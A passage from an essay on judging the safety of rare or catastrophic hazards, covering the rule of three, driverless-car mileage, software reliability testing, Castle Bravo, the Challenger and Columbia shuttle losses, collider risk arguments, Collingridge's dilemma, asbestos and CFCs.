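The probability that the true rate lies below 3/n depends partly on what people had reason to believe before they collected the data, so the bound does not mean that this probability is 95%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for including such prior knowledge in the calculation because "It is better to be candid than conservative". *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the rule's pessimism builds up when analysts combine several such bounds. So 3/n is the limit that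 a clean record sets by itself, not a good best guess of the rate. Anyone who claims a much lower risk needs some other reason, such as knowledge of how the failure would have to happen.

When a failure is rare, measuring its rate takes a long record. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. The American rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a test fleet of 100 cars, running day and night at 25 miles an hour, about twelve and a half years. If the cars' true rate was 1.09, estimating it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

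The national rate has hardly changed. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts it at 1.10, which makes the required distance about 273 million miles. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that the robotaxi company Waymo had covered almost that distance, 271.3 million driverless miles, by the end of June 2026.

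Those miles included at least one death, however. The news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. The Waymo may have done nothing wrong, but the national rate also counts deaths regardless of fault. The report covers deaths only from June 2025 to May 2026, so the total over all of Waymo's miles may be higher. One death raises the upper bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, which over Waymo's distance is 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles. A company with exactly one death would need about 430 million miles to show a rate below 1.10, and each further death would add to that distance.

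Waymo's record is much more informative about injuries than about deaths, because injuries are far more common. Clubic reports that researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, found that over 50 million miles Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. It would be reasonable to expect fewer deaths as well, but that depends on assumptions about how crashes kill people. It also matters whether the early miles are still relevant after years of software changes, which can't be determined by counting miles.

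### One failure in a billion hours

Some machines have to be far more reliable than cars. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, studied computers that control aircraft and other systems where a failure can kill. Designers of such systems typically aim for a probability of failure between one in ten million and one in a billion over missions of one to ten hours.

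By the rule of three, showing that a system meets a target of one failure per billion hours would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 342,000 years on one computer, or 342 years on a thousand computers side by side. Butler and Finelli's own example is stricter, allowing a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this target would fail about once in 10 billion hours on average. The expected wait for the first failure would be more than 1.1 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies, though testers can seldom afford more than ten.

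One shortcut is to measure how quickly a program improves as programmers remove its bugs, and to extend the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs with one bug removed and on less than 0.1% with six removed. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target once programmers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years because later bugs cause failures more and more rarely.

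Another approach is to have three teams write the program separately and use the majority output, so that the system fails only when at least two versions are wrong together. If each version fails independently once in a million runs, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours. Testers can check the one-in-a-million figure in a reasonable time, so this approach seems to avoid the problem.

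The estimate depends entirely on the versions failing independently. If they tend to fail on the same inputs, the probability of failure in an hour could be as high as 1%. The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers write 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict, presumably because programmers find the same things difficult.

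Testing cannot establish independence at the level required. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, coincident failures would bring down the system about three times in 10 billion hours. If the true rate of coincident failures were one in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably show none. The testers might then conclude that the versions were independent and overstate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 300.

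Butler and Finelli calculate, however, that testing would take only 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day in use but that testers can feed ten inputs a second. They doubt this helps much in practice, because slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and a flight-control computer already receives ten or more inputs a second.

A large fleet in service builds up hours much faster than a laboratory can, but still too slowly. If 5,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, they log 15 million hours a year and take two centuries to reach 3 billion. Passengers would also be exposed to the risk during the test.

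Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either lower the target or give up trying to demonstrate it by experiment. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise finds that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Flight software may still be as reliable as its makers hope, but they need grounds for confidence other than a failure count. One option is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Because the proof starts from how the program works, it is closer to causal understanding than to a track record, though it cannot show that the specification is right.

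### Harms that happen once, or only in new conditions

The rule of three applies only when people can repeat a trial many times and the next trial will resemble the earlier ones, and some of the worst harms meet neither condition.

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If the 81 years since then were independent trials, the upper bound on the annual chance of an attack would be 3/81, or about 3.7%. At that rate, an attack within the next twenty years would be slightly more likely than not. The true rate may be far lower, but 81 years without an attack are too few to show it. Waiting for attacks is not an acceptable way to learn the rate, because even one is too many. If a harm would kill everyone, the record can only contain zeros, because nobody would survive to record the event.

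Causal understanding helps here because it lets people use evidence from events they can repeat. A dam may stand for a century without facing an extreme flood. Engineers can still calculate whether the wall would hold, because they can test the processes that would decide the outcome. They can crush thousands of samples of concrete and measure how water pressure rises with depth. A bounding argument can help without any such calculation. If the reservoir holds too little water to reach the nearest village, a failure of the wall would not flood it.

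Even a long record of safe use may not predict what happens when conditions change. By the 1950s doctors had given the antibiotic chloramphenicol to very large numbers of adults and older children, most of whom tolerated it well. When they gave newborn babies comparable doses for their weight, some turned grey and died. A newborn's liver is not mature enough to clear the drug, so it builds up in the blood. The earlier record was accurate, but it didn't cover newborns. Someone who knew how the liver disposes of chloramphenicol, and how newborn livers differ, could have foreseen the danger.

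The same drug also shows that a clean record does not rule out a rare harm. It destroys the bone marrow's ability to make blood in roughly one patient in 30,000. By the rule of three, ruling out a harm of that frequency would take about 90,000 patients without a case, far more than most trials include before a drug goes on sale.

### How much understanding is enough

There is no agreed standard for how much a person must know to understand a hazard. Elgin's definition does not settle this, because "comprehensive" and "true enough" are matters of degree. A builder can always say the team knows enough, while an opponent can point to something still unexplained. After 180 years of research, anaesthetists can keep almost any patient safely unconscious but cannot fully explain unconsciousness. Whether they "understand" anaesthesia seems to depend on what the word means. If so, a regulator who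 required understanding would not be setting a definite standard.

Prediction can test whether someone understands a hazard. People who claim to understand it can write down, before a test, what will happen and what result would prove them wrong. The test should use conditions that nobody has tried, since a track record is enough to predict what happens under familiar ones. The prediction should also be hard to get right by luck. Anyone might have guessed that the pen on Fermi's chart recorder would rise when a control rod came out, but Fermi predicted where it would stop. Someone with a one in five chance of guessing right each time would make six correct predictions in a row about once in 15,600 attempts. Prediction is also one of five abilities that Barrett and colleagues would require a decision-maker to demonstrate.

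This reply answers much of the objection, but not all of it. Success in safe conditions does not guarantee success in dangerous ones, where effects that were too weak to notice before may dominate. Nobody can stage a catastrophe to check a forecast of it, so people have to test smaller versions or separate parts and infer from the results how the real thing would unfold.

Someone also has to decide how accurate the predictions must be and how far beyond past experience they must reach. That depends on what people plan to do and how bad a mistake would be. A surgeon using ether in 1847 needed to predict the effect of a dose on one patient, whereas people who plan to release a substance into the stratosphere, where they could not recover it, need to predict much more.

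A threshold can be useful even if it is a convention. The 95% confidence level in the rule of three is a convention too, and Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% for components. To show a death rate no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 64 million miles without a death at 50% confidence, 275 million at 95% and 422 million at 99%. People may disagree about which confidence level to require, but once they choose one, anyone can check whether the fleet has met it.

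## Hazards wrongly thought to be understood

Experts can sincerely believe they understand a hazard well enough and still be wrong. The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb and the managers of the American space shuttle were qualified and had a good deal of data. Both groups predicted from what they knew that harm would stay within certain limits, and in both cases the harm exceeded those limits.

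### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a new hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, the laboratory's scientists predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the bomb released 15. National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) puts the prediction at 6 megatons, and *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives a range of 4 to 8.

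The bomb got much of its energy from fusing two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium. Its fuel was a solid compound of deuterium and lithium. A neutron that strikes lithium-6, the rarer natural form of lithium, splits it and produces tritium, so the designers used lithium enriched to about 40% lithium-6. The rest was lithium-7. On the usual account, which Yudkowsky and Soares repeat in their web supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, the designers assumed that lithium-7 would do nothing. But a fast enough neutron can also break up lithium-7 and produce tritium. The explosion released enormous numbers of fast neutrons, so the lithium-7 added to the yield.

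Specialists now dispute this account. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call it false. They agree that fast neutrons make tritium from lithium-7, but deny that the designers' failure to allow for this explains the extra yield. Los Alamos National Laboratory also lists a paper by the same two physicists and three colleagues on "the Puzzle of the Castle Bravo Prediction". Whatever the cause, the prediction was too low by a factor of about two or more, but people who cite Bravo as a case of mistaken understanding may be wrong about what the mistake was.

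According to *The Bravo Accident*, the planners also knew that some winds might blow towards the nearest inhabited atolls. They calculated that debris would take 12 to 15 hours to reach Rongelap or Rongerik, and that by then its radioactivity would have decayed to a safe level. Instead, high winds carried the cloud east, and heavy fallout irradiated the people of Rongelap and Utirik, American servicemen on Rongerik, and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*. Many of them fell ill with radiation sickness, and the boat's radio operator died six months later.

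The designers had little warning that they were wrong, apart from the novelty of the fuel. The United States had not tested a bomb of this design with lithium fuel before, so the designers had no earlier results to compare with their calculations. Fermi's advance estimate for his reactor had also been wrong in the dangerous direction, but he could take a reading every day as the pile grew. A bomb explodes all at once, so its designers could not check their estimate in this way. The planners could still have evacuated the nearest atolls before the test, which would have protected the islanders from an unnoticed error in the physics.

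### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped from one of its two solid-fuel boosters through a joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Engineers at NASA, the American space agency, had found that hot gas had eaten into some of the rings on earlier flights and sometimes got past them.

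In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman describes how officials interpreted damage to the shuttle's O-rings. On one flight, erosion had gone a third of the way through a ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius. Officials concluded that the rings had "a safety factor of three".

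Feynman compared this to a bridge with a safety factor of three, built to carry three times its expected load. If the expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the design has failed and the bridge has no safety factor. The designers had not meant the O-rings to erode, so any erosion was a sign that they did not understand something happening in the joint. The erosion also varied between flights and between joints, and nobody could explain why.

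NASA had a mathematical model of O-ring erosion. It used ordinary physics to calculate the heat reaching the ring, then assumed that the depth of erosion rose as the 0.58 power of the heat. That exponent came from fitting a line to measurements on a similar material, some of which were double or half the value the line gave. From that scatter alone, erosion on a flight where the formula gave a third of a radius might have reached two thirds. In a test, a ring had failed at a depth of one radius. A stronger gas jet could have deepened the erosion that far, and the jet's strength was unpredictable because it depended on holes that formed in the joint's putty. Officials treated a record of partial failures, and a formula that summarised it, as an understanding of what caused the erosion.

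Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. The 24 successful flights before the Challenger accident were too few to support the managers' figure. By the rule of three, they ruled out only loss rates above about 12%.

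Better evidence was available from other rockets. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for a mature design, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be. The shuttle eventually flew 135 times, and two flights ended in disaster. If the true rate had been 1 in 100,000, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million.

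Feynman found a similar pattern in the rules for the shuttle's main engines. NASA's original rule was to certify an engine for a given running time only if two sample engines had each run for twice that time without failing. Cracks then appeared in the turbine blades of a fuel pump, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and the rule became that no blade should run for longer than that. Officials also proposed to count only a completely broken blade as a failure, although the American aviation regulator counts a cracked one. Under the officials' definition, no engine had failed and the cracks were a maintenance problem.

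### Columbia

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the shuttle Columbia launched, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and made a hole in the front edge of the left wing. When Columbia returned to the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas entered the wing, the shuttle broke up, and its seven astronauts died.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) sets out NASA's categories for such problems. A problem was "in family" if NASA had "previously experienced, analyzed, and understood" it. Performance outside the permitted limits could also count as in family if NASA had seen it before and the shuttle programme specifically approved it. A problem was "out of family" if it was new or lay outside the expected range. An "accepted risk" was a threat that people knew and understood but could not completely eliminate, and whose circumstances they considered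 unlikely to recur.

Foam loss did not meet these definitions. It recurred often, appearing in pictures of 65 of the 79 flights for which NASA had images, and it was not understood. Engineers had made small vent holes in the foam because they believed trapped gas was blowing pieces off, but the board's experiments suggested that other mechanisms might be involved. The design rules had allowed the tank to shed no debris except through some normal wear caused by heating.

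NASA's view of the foam changed gradually. After Columbia's first flight in 1981, technicians had to replace more than 300 of its heat-shield tiles. Engineers said they would have had difficulty clearing the shuttle to fly if they had known how much debris would hit it. In 1983 a piece measuring 19 by 12 inches came off the left "bipod ramp", a block of foam where the tank is attached to the shuttle. NASA repaired the tiles and declared the problem closed without recording any fix for the cause. In 1992, after another loss from the same place, one NASA office called the damage an "accepted flight risk", while another said it was not a safety issue. By 1993 NASA was describing foam debris in its paperwork as "in-family". According to the board, each successful landing seems to have made engineers and managers more inclined to see foam loss as inevitable, and as either harmless or acceptable.

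A much clearer warning had come in 1988, when debris from a booster knocked a tile off the shuttle Atlantis. The missing tile happened to be over a thick aluminium plate. The commander later told the board that without the plate the heat might have burned through.

In October 2002, foam from the left bipod ramp hit one of Atlantis's boosters. When NASA had noticed such losses before, it had recorded them as "in-flight anomalies", which it had to resolve or show to be harmless before the next launch. This time managers instead asked for an analysis and let the deadline slip until after two more flights, the second of them Columbia's. At the review before the first of those flights, the manager responsible for the tank argued that foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights and that the chance of losing foam was no higher or lower than before. The board pointed out that he could just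 as accurately have said that the chance was as high as ever.

NASA's safety office told the same review that there was a 99% chance that foam would not come off that area again. The board found that it had come off on 7 of the 72 flights with usable pictures, or about 10%. Those seven include Columbia's last flight and two losses that nobody noticed at the time, but the four that NASA knew about before that launch still amount to more than 5% of the 72 flights.

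During the flight, engineers first classed the foam strike on Columbia as out-of-family. To estimate the damage, they used Crater, a program that calculates how deeply debris penetrates the tiles. It gave a depth greater than the thickness of the tile. The engineers discounted this result because Crater had overestimated damage in tests and because it ignored a tougher layer at the bottom of each tile. But those tests had used projectiles no larger than 3 cubic inches, and the foam was about 400 times as large.

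For the carbon panels on the wing's front edge, the engineers used a similar formula based on tests with ice. It predicted that debris would go through at impact angles above 15 degrees, and in one of their scenarios the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees. They judged that foam would not penetrate even then, because it is less dense than ice, though some were uneasy. Managers declined to request pictures of the wing. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, reread the argument from the earlier review while Columbia was in orbit and wrote that the "Rationale was lousy then and still is". The board concluded that she was mostly concerned about what the strike meant for the next launch.

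This is easier to see in hindsight, because investigators pay most attention to the oddities that came before an accident. Complicated machines often behave in unexpected ways, and if NASA had grounded the shuttle until it could explain every oddity, the shuttle might never have flown. That is a reasonable defence of flying with some unexplained faults, but not of claiming to understand them. Managers could have told the astronauts that nobody knew why the foam came off or how large a piece might hit the shuttle, and that they proposed to fly anyway. The astronauts might still have agreed, knowing that the hazard was not understood.

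### The chance that the argument is wrong

When managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, they were giving the probability of a loss on the assumption that their reasoning was correct. Ord and his colleagues, philosophers then at Oxford, argue that this is true of every calculated risk, and that the full probability has two parts:

P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(argument sound) + P(harm | argument unsound) × P(argument unsound)

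The upright bar means "given that". A safety report usually supplies only P(harm | argument sound).

Suppose there was a 99% chance that the shuttle managers' reasoning was sound and the risk was 1 in 100,000, as they claimed. Suppose also that if their reasoning was unsound, the risk was the engineers' 1 in 100. The first case contributes just under 1 in 100,000 to the overall risk, and the second contributes 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. The total is about eleven times the managers' figure, even though the calculation assumes that they were almost certainly right.

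Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, any of which can fail. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a failure of theory, because nobody then knew that radioactivity heats the Earth. Ord and colleagues class Bravo as a failure of the model, relying on the lithium-7 account that Bates and Chadwick reject. Their example of a calculation error is a spacecraft that NASA lost at Mars in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric.

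The main example is the safety of particle colliders. Physicists have considered whether a collider might make a black hole that swallows the Earth, or a "strangelet", a clump of hypothetical matter that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself. They have also considered whether it might set off a change in the vacuum of space that spreads at the speed of light. The usual reassurance is that cosmic rays have caused such collisions for billions of years, and the Moon and stars have survived them.

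A difference between cosmic rays and colliders complicates this argument. A cosmic ray hits something that is standing still, so whatever the collision creates flies off very fast and has little chance to interact. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and may leave something moving slowly. In 1999 Dar, De Rujula and colleagues addressed this for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in New York State by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Any strangelets these collisions made would slow down in the galaxy's magnetic fields and end up inside newly forming stars, so estimates of how often stars explode could limit how often this happens. They put the risk at no more than 2 in a billion per year of running the collider.

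Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues support a figure of this order with a study estimating that between 1 and 10 in every 1,000 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Physicists may make fewer mistakes, but the RHIC argument has around 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

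The result depends heavily on how likely a disaster would be if the argument were unsound. In this table, the last three columns are chances in a billion per year:

| Chance of disaster if the argument is unsound | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 1,000 | 1,002 |
| 1 in a million | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 in a billion | 2 | 0.001 | 2 |

The second term is larger whenever this chance is above about 1 in 500,000. At 1 in 1,000, the total is about 500 times the published bound. The second term matters more when the published figure is lower. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking at Oxford about colliders, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If his argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the total could be that low only if the probability of disaster given a flaw were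 below 10⁻³⁷.

A physicist can reply that a disaster may be extremely unlikely even if the argument for safety is unsound. An error in the estimated number of exploding stars would invalidate the argument, but it would not make strangelets more likely to exist. The RHIC argument did have a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. The argument treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, however rare such planets were. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year, which is lower than the original bound.

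Ord and colleagues accept that nobody knows how likely a disaster would be if the safety argument were flawed, but they think it too bold to assume a tiny figure without a reason. Their example is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. Suppose people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it. With 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%.

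Many physicists would probably think 0.15% far too high. A strangelet disaster, for instance, would happen only if strange matter were more stable than ordinary matter, a collider could make negatively charged clumps of it, and those clumps interacted readily with ordinary atoms. Critics have also objected that the reasoning would forbid harmless acts such as dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues answer, much as Hansson did about the second bridge to Denmark, that not dropping it seems just as dangerous. That answer is less convincing for colliders, because physicists have described specific ways in which one might cause a disaster. The formula shows that people cannot take the published bound as the probability of disaster until they have some other reason to think disaster unlikely, but it does not establish how dangerous colliders are.

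The best way to supply such a reason is to give a further argument that does not depend on the one in doubt. Steven Giddings and Mangano did this for black holes at the LHC in 2008:

- Several different physical theories imply that any black hole a collider made would decay almost at once.
- If black holes did not decay, they would probably keep their electric charge. Black holes made by cosmic rays would then not pass harmlessly through the Earth, so its survival would be evidence that colliders are safe too.
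- If black holes were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

If each argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws were independent, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a billion. But the arguments about charge and about dense stars both rely on what cosmic rays would produce, and the same two authors put all three together. Even a 1 in 100,000 chance of a single mistake that undermined all three would make them at least 10,000 times more likely to fail together than if their flaws were independent. Physical safeguards that share a weakness have the same problem.

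### Earned and unearned confidence

Outsiders usually cannot check an expert's calculations, but they can look at how experts treat results that don't fit. Fermi used his readings to change the top of his pile. NASA responded to cracked blades and falling foam by loosening its limits. Loosening a limit can be right if someone has learned more about the cause. Feynman accepted that cracks in turbine blades might grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them, but he worried that NASA relied on this without knowing how reliably it was true.

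Examining alarming results more strictly than reassuring ones is also a bad sign. If Crater had shown only a shallow dent in Columbia's tiles, probably no one would have rejected the result because the foam was 400 times too large for the program. Large disagreements inside an organisation are another warning. Feynman reports that NASA's managers put the chance of an engine failure at 1 in 100,000, while their engineers put it at 1 in 300. An outsider who heard only the managers' figure would not have known that the engineers disagreed.

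Ord and colleagues recommend testing a risk estimate on smaller and more frequent events. A theory that gives a probability for a catastrophe often gives one for minor accidents too, and people can compare that with how often such accidents have happened. NASA could have tested its 99% forecast about the foam this way, using pictures it already had. Ord and colleagues also suggest having others repeat the calculations, and appointing a separate "red team" to look for reasons the reassuring answer might be wrong.

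These checks would have been least useful before Castle Bravo, because its designers had no series of odd results to explain away and no smaller accidents with the same fuel to compare with their forecast. A red team might have questioned the yield, but it could easily have shared the designers' assumptions. When people try something new at full scale, warning signs may be missing only because nobody has had a chance to see them.

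## Hazards understood only after the technology had spread

Builders who cannot foresee every harm can still put a technology into use and correct whatever goes wrong. Doctors learned to use ether this way. But this approach works only if people can still change the technology once they know its harms, and by then millions may depend on it.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes part of his summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

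Collingridge thought control was still possible. According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), he recommended "corrigible" technologies, meaning ones whose mistakes can be corrected. He also advised societies to keep several options open so that they never rely on just one. For example, a country with many small power plants of different kinds can close one kind if it turns out to be dangerous, whereas a country with a few huge plants of a single design may have to keep running them.

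Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, treats knowledge and control as separate conditions that can each be strong or weak. Knowledge covers what the risks are, which activities affect them and how the harm comes about. Control here means a society's power to intervene, which takes technical skill, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support. Parson, a professor of environmental law, sorts past and present cases into six loose groups:

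| Kind of hazard | Knowledge | Control | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| New technology, familiar cause of harm | Good | Late, but catches up | Pollution from burning fuel |
| Complex system with built-in safeguards | Limited | Strong | Civil aviation, nuclear power |
| Extreme risk from research itself | Very weak | Very strong | Early genetic engineering, particle colliders |
| Newly discovered cause of harm | Weak at first | Weak at first | Smog, acid rain, ozone loss |
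| Harm that depends on how people respond | Weak | Weak | Smartphones, genetic enhancement of children |
| Loosely defined technology | Very weak | Very weak | Synthetic biology, artificial intelligence |

A new technology does not always bring Collingridge's dilemma. A new type of engine still burns fuel, and chemists already know what burning fuel produces. Parson therefore expects more trouble from a newly discovered cause of harm than from a new technology itself. Airlines and nuclear operators are few and technically competent, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety rules in principle, so they can also make up for limited knowledge with backup systems. Parson counts both industries as successes, but admits that a few decades may be too short to judge how well people manage rare disasters.

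For the harder cases, Parson suggests that risk assessors ask more speculative questions, such as how people might want to use a new capability. He also suggests that governments impose some controls before they know exactly which ones they need, then tighten or loosen them as evidence comes in. This would give more power to technical experts and less to elected bodies, which Parson acknowledges is a serious drawback. It would also restrict some things that later prove harmless.

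### Asbestos, 1898 to 1999

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists heat and fire. Miners began digging white asbestos at Thetford in Canada in 1879, and within twenty years manufacturers had developed more than 100 products from it. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos* (2001), trace the first warning to Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, who reported lung injuries among asbestos workers in 1898. A government medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and found sharp, jagged particles.

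A year later Montague Murray, a London doctor, saw a 33-year-old man whose lungs were diseased after fourteen years of asbestos work. The man said he was the only one still alive of the ten people who were working in his room when he started. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but added that factories now reportedly took much more trouble to keep dust down. Nobody checked the nine deaths, and the inquiry did not recognise asbestos as a cause of industrial disease. The same year, a French factory inspector reported about 50 deaths among women who worked in asbestos textiles. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

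Much stronger evidence came in 1930. E. R. A. Merewether, a medical inspector, and C. W. Price, a factory inspector, studied 363 asbestos workers and found that a quarter had asbestosis, lung scarring caused by the dust. The rate was 66% among those with at least 20 years in the job and zero among those with less than four. The true rates were probably higher, because the study left out people who had already quit through illness. In 1931 the government introduced the world's first asbestos dust controls. They covered only parts of manufacturing and left out workers who installed or removed asbestos. Inspectors had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968.

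The link with cancer took longer to establish. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported that long-serving workers at the Turner Brothers factory in Rochdale had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. The company had commissioned the study, and its directors tried to suppress the result. In 1960 researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. They found that 45 of 47 patients had been exposed to asbestos, some as children playing on waste dumps. A few months of exposure seemed to be enough to cause the cancer, which took about 40 years to appear. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma.

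Even so, asbestos imports into what is now the European Union did not peak until the mid-1970s. Britain set a new limit on factory dust in 1969, but it took no account of cancer. Julian Peto, who studied asbestos cancers, later told a government inquiry that one worker in ten would still get asbestosis at that limit. The Independent reports that the limit rested on a single company study, and that one of the men who did the study later called it "not adequate for the purpose". Britain decided in 1998 to ban all asbestos, and the ban took effect in 1999.

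When Gee and Greenberg wrote, asbestos cancers were killing about 3,000 people a year in Britain, and the number was rising. They estimated that 250,000 to 400,000 people were likely to die in the European Union over 35 years. A Dutch study they cite estimated that the Netherlands could have avoided some 34,000 of an expected 52,600 cases by banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993.

Collingridge's dilemma explains only part of this delay. According to Bartrip's *Too little, too late* (1998), historians broadly agree that British regulation came long after people understood the hazards. In the inspectors' defence, the asbestos industry was tiny in the early 1900s and seemed to be reducing its dust. That defence is much weaker after 1930, when the government had good evidence about asbestosis and did little to enforce its own rules.

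Mesothelioma fits the dilemma better. If it takes about 40 years to appear, an industry that began in 1879 would have caused few cases by 1898, however carefully Deane had looked. But stricter dust control to prevent asbestosis would also have prevented many of the cancers, so acting on a known hazard can reduce unknown ones too.

### CFCs and the ozone layer

Early household refrigerators used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, and leaks could poison the people in the house. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, a chemist working for General Motors, and his colleagues found a replacement in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. CFCs were non-flammable and much less toxic than the gases they replaced, and two years later Midgley demonstrated their safety to an audience of chemists by inhaling some and blowing out a candle with it. Manufacturers later used CFCs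 in air conditioners, spray cans and foam.

CFCs are safe to handle because they hardly react with anything. For the same reason, nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they accumulate. In the early 1970s the chemist James Lovelock found traces of one CFC in the air all over the Atlantic. He and his colleagues wrote in 1973 that its presence posed no conceivable hazard. They were right about poisoning and fire, the only hazards anyone had in mind.

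In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a paper in *Nature* about where the gases end up. CFCs drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom (Cl) then reacts with ozone (O₃), which shields the ground from ultraviolet light:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The two reactions turn ozone and a free oxygen atom into ordinary oxygen and release the chlorine atom, which can then react with more ozone. A single chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before another reaction removes it.

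Molina and Rowland had predicted ozone loss from chemistry but had not measured any. In 1978 the United States banned most CFC spray cans, largely because of that prediction, but other uses of CFCs kept growing. The forecasts changed as chemists revised the reaction rates. The US National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of the eventual loss from about 16% in 1979 to 2 to 4% in 1984, which seemed to weaken the case for further action.

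In May 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their station at Halley had fallen by about a third compared with earlier decades. Molina and Rowland had been right that chlorine was dangerous, but nobody had predicted this "ozone hole", either where the worst damage would occur or how fast. The models had left out reactions that turn chlorine into forms that attack ozone, which take place on the surface of icy clouds in the very cold polar stratosphere.

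In September 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. They signed it shortly before scientists published the measurements that confirmed chlorine as the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole. Governments later tightened the agreement, and industrial countries stopped nearly all production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

The harm continued after production ended because CFCs break down slowly. CFC-12, one of the main CFCs, has an atmospheric lifetime of about 100 years, so the share left after t years without new emissions is e^(−t/100), or about 61% after 50 years. The United Nations' 2022 assessment projected that ozone over Antarctica would return to its 1980 level in about 2066, 92 years after Molina and Rowland's warning.

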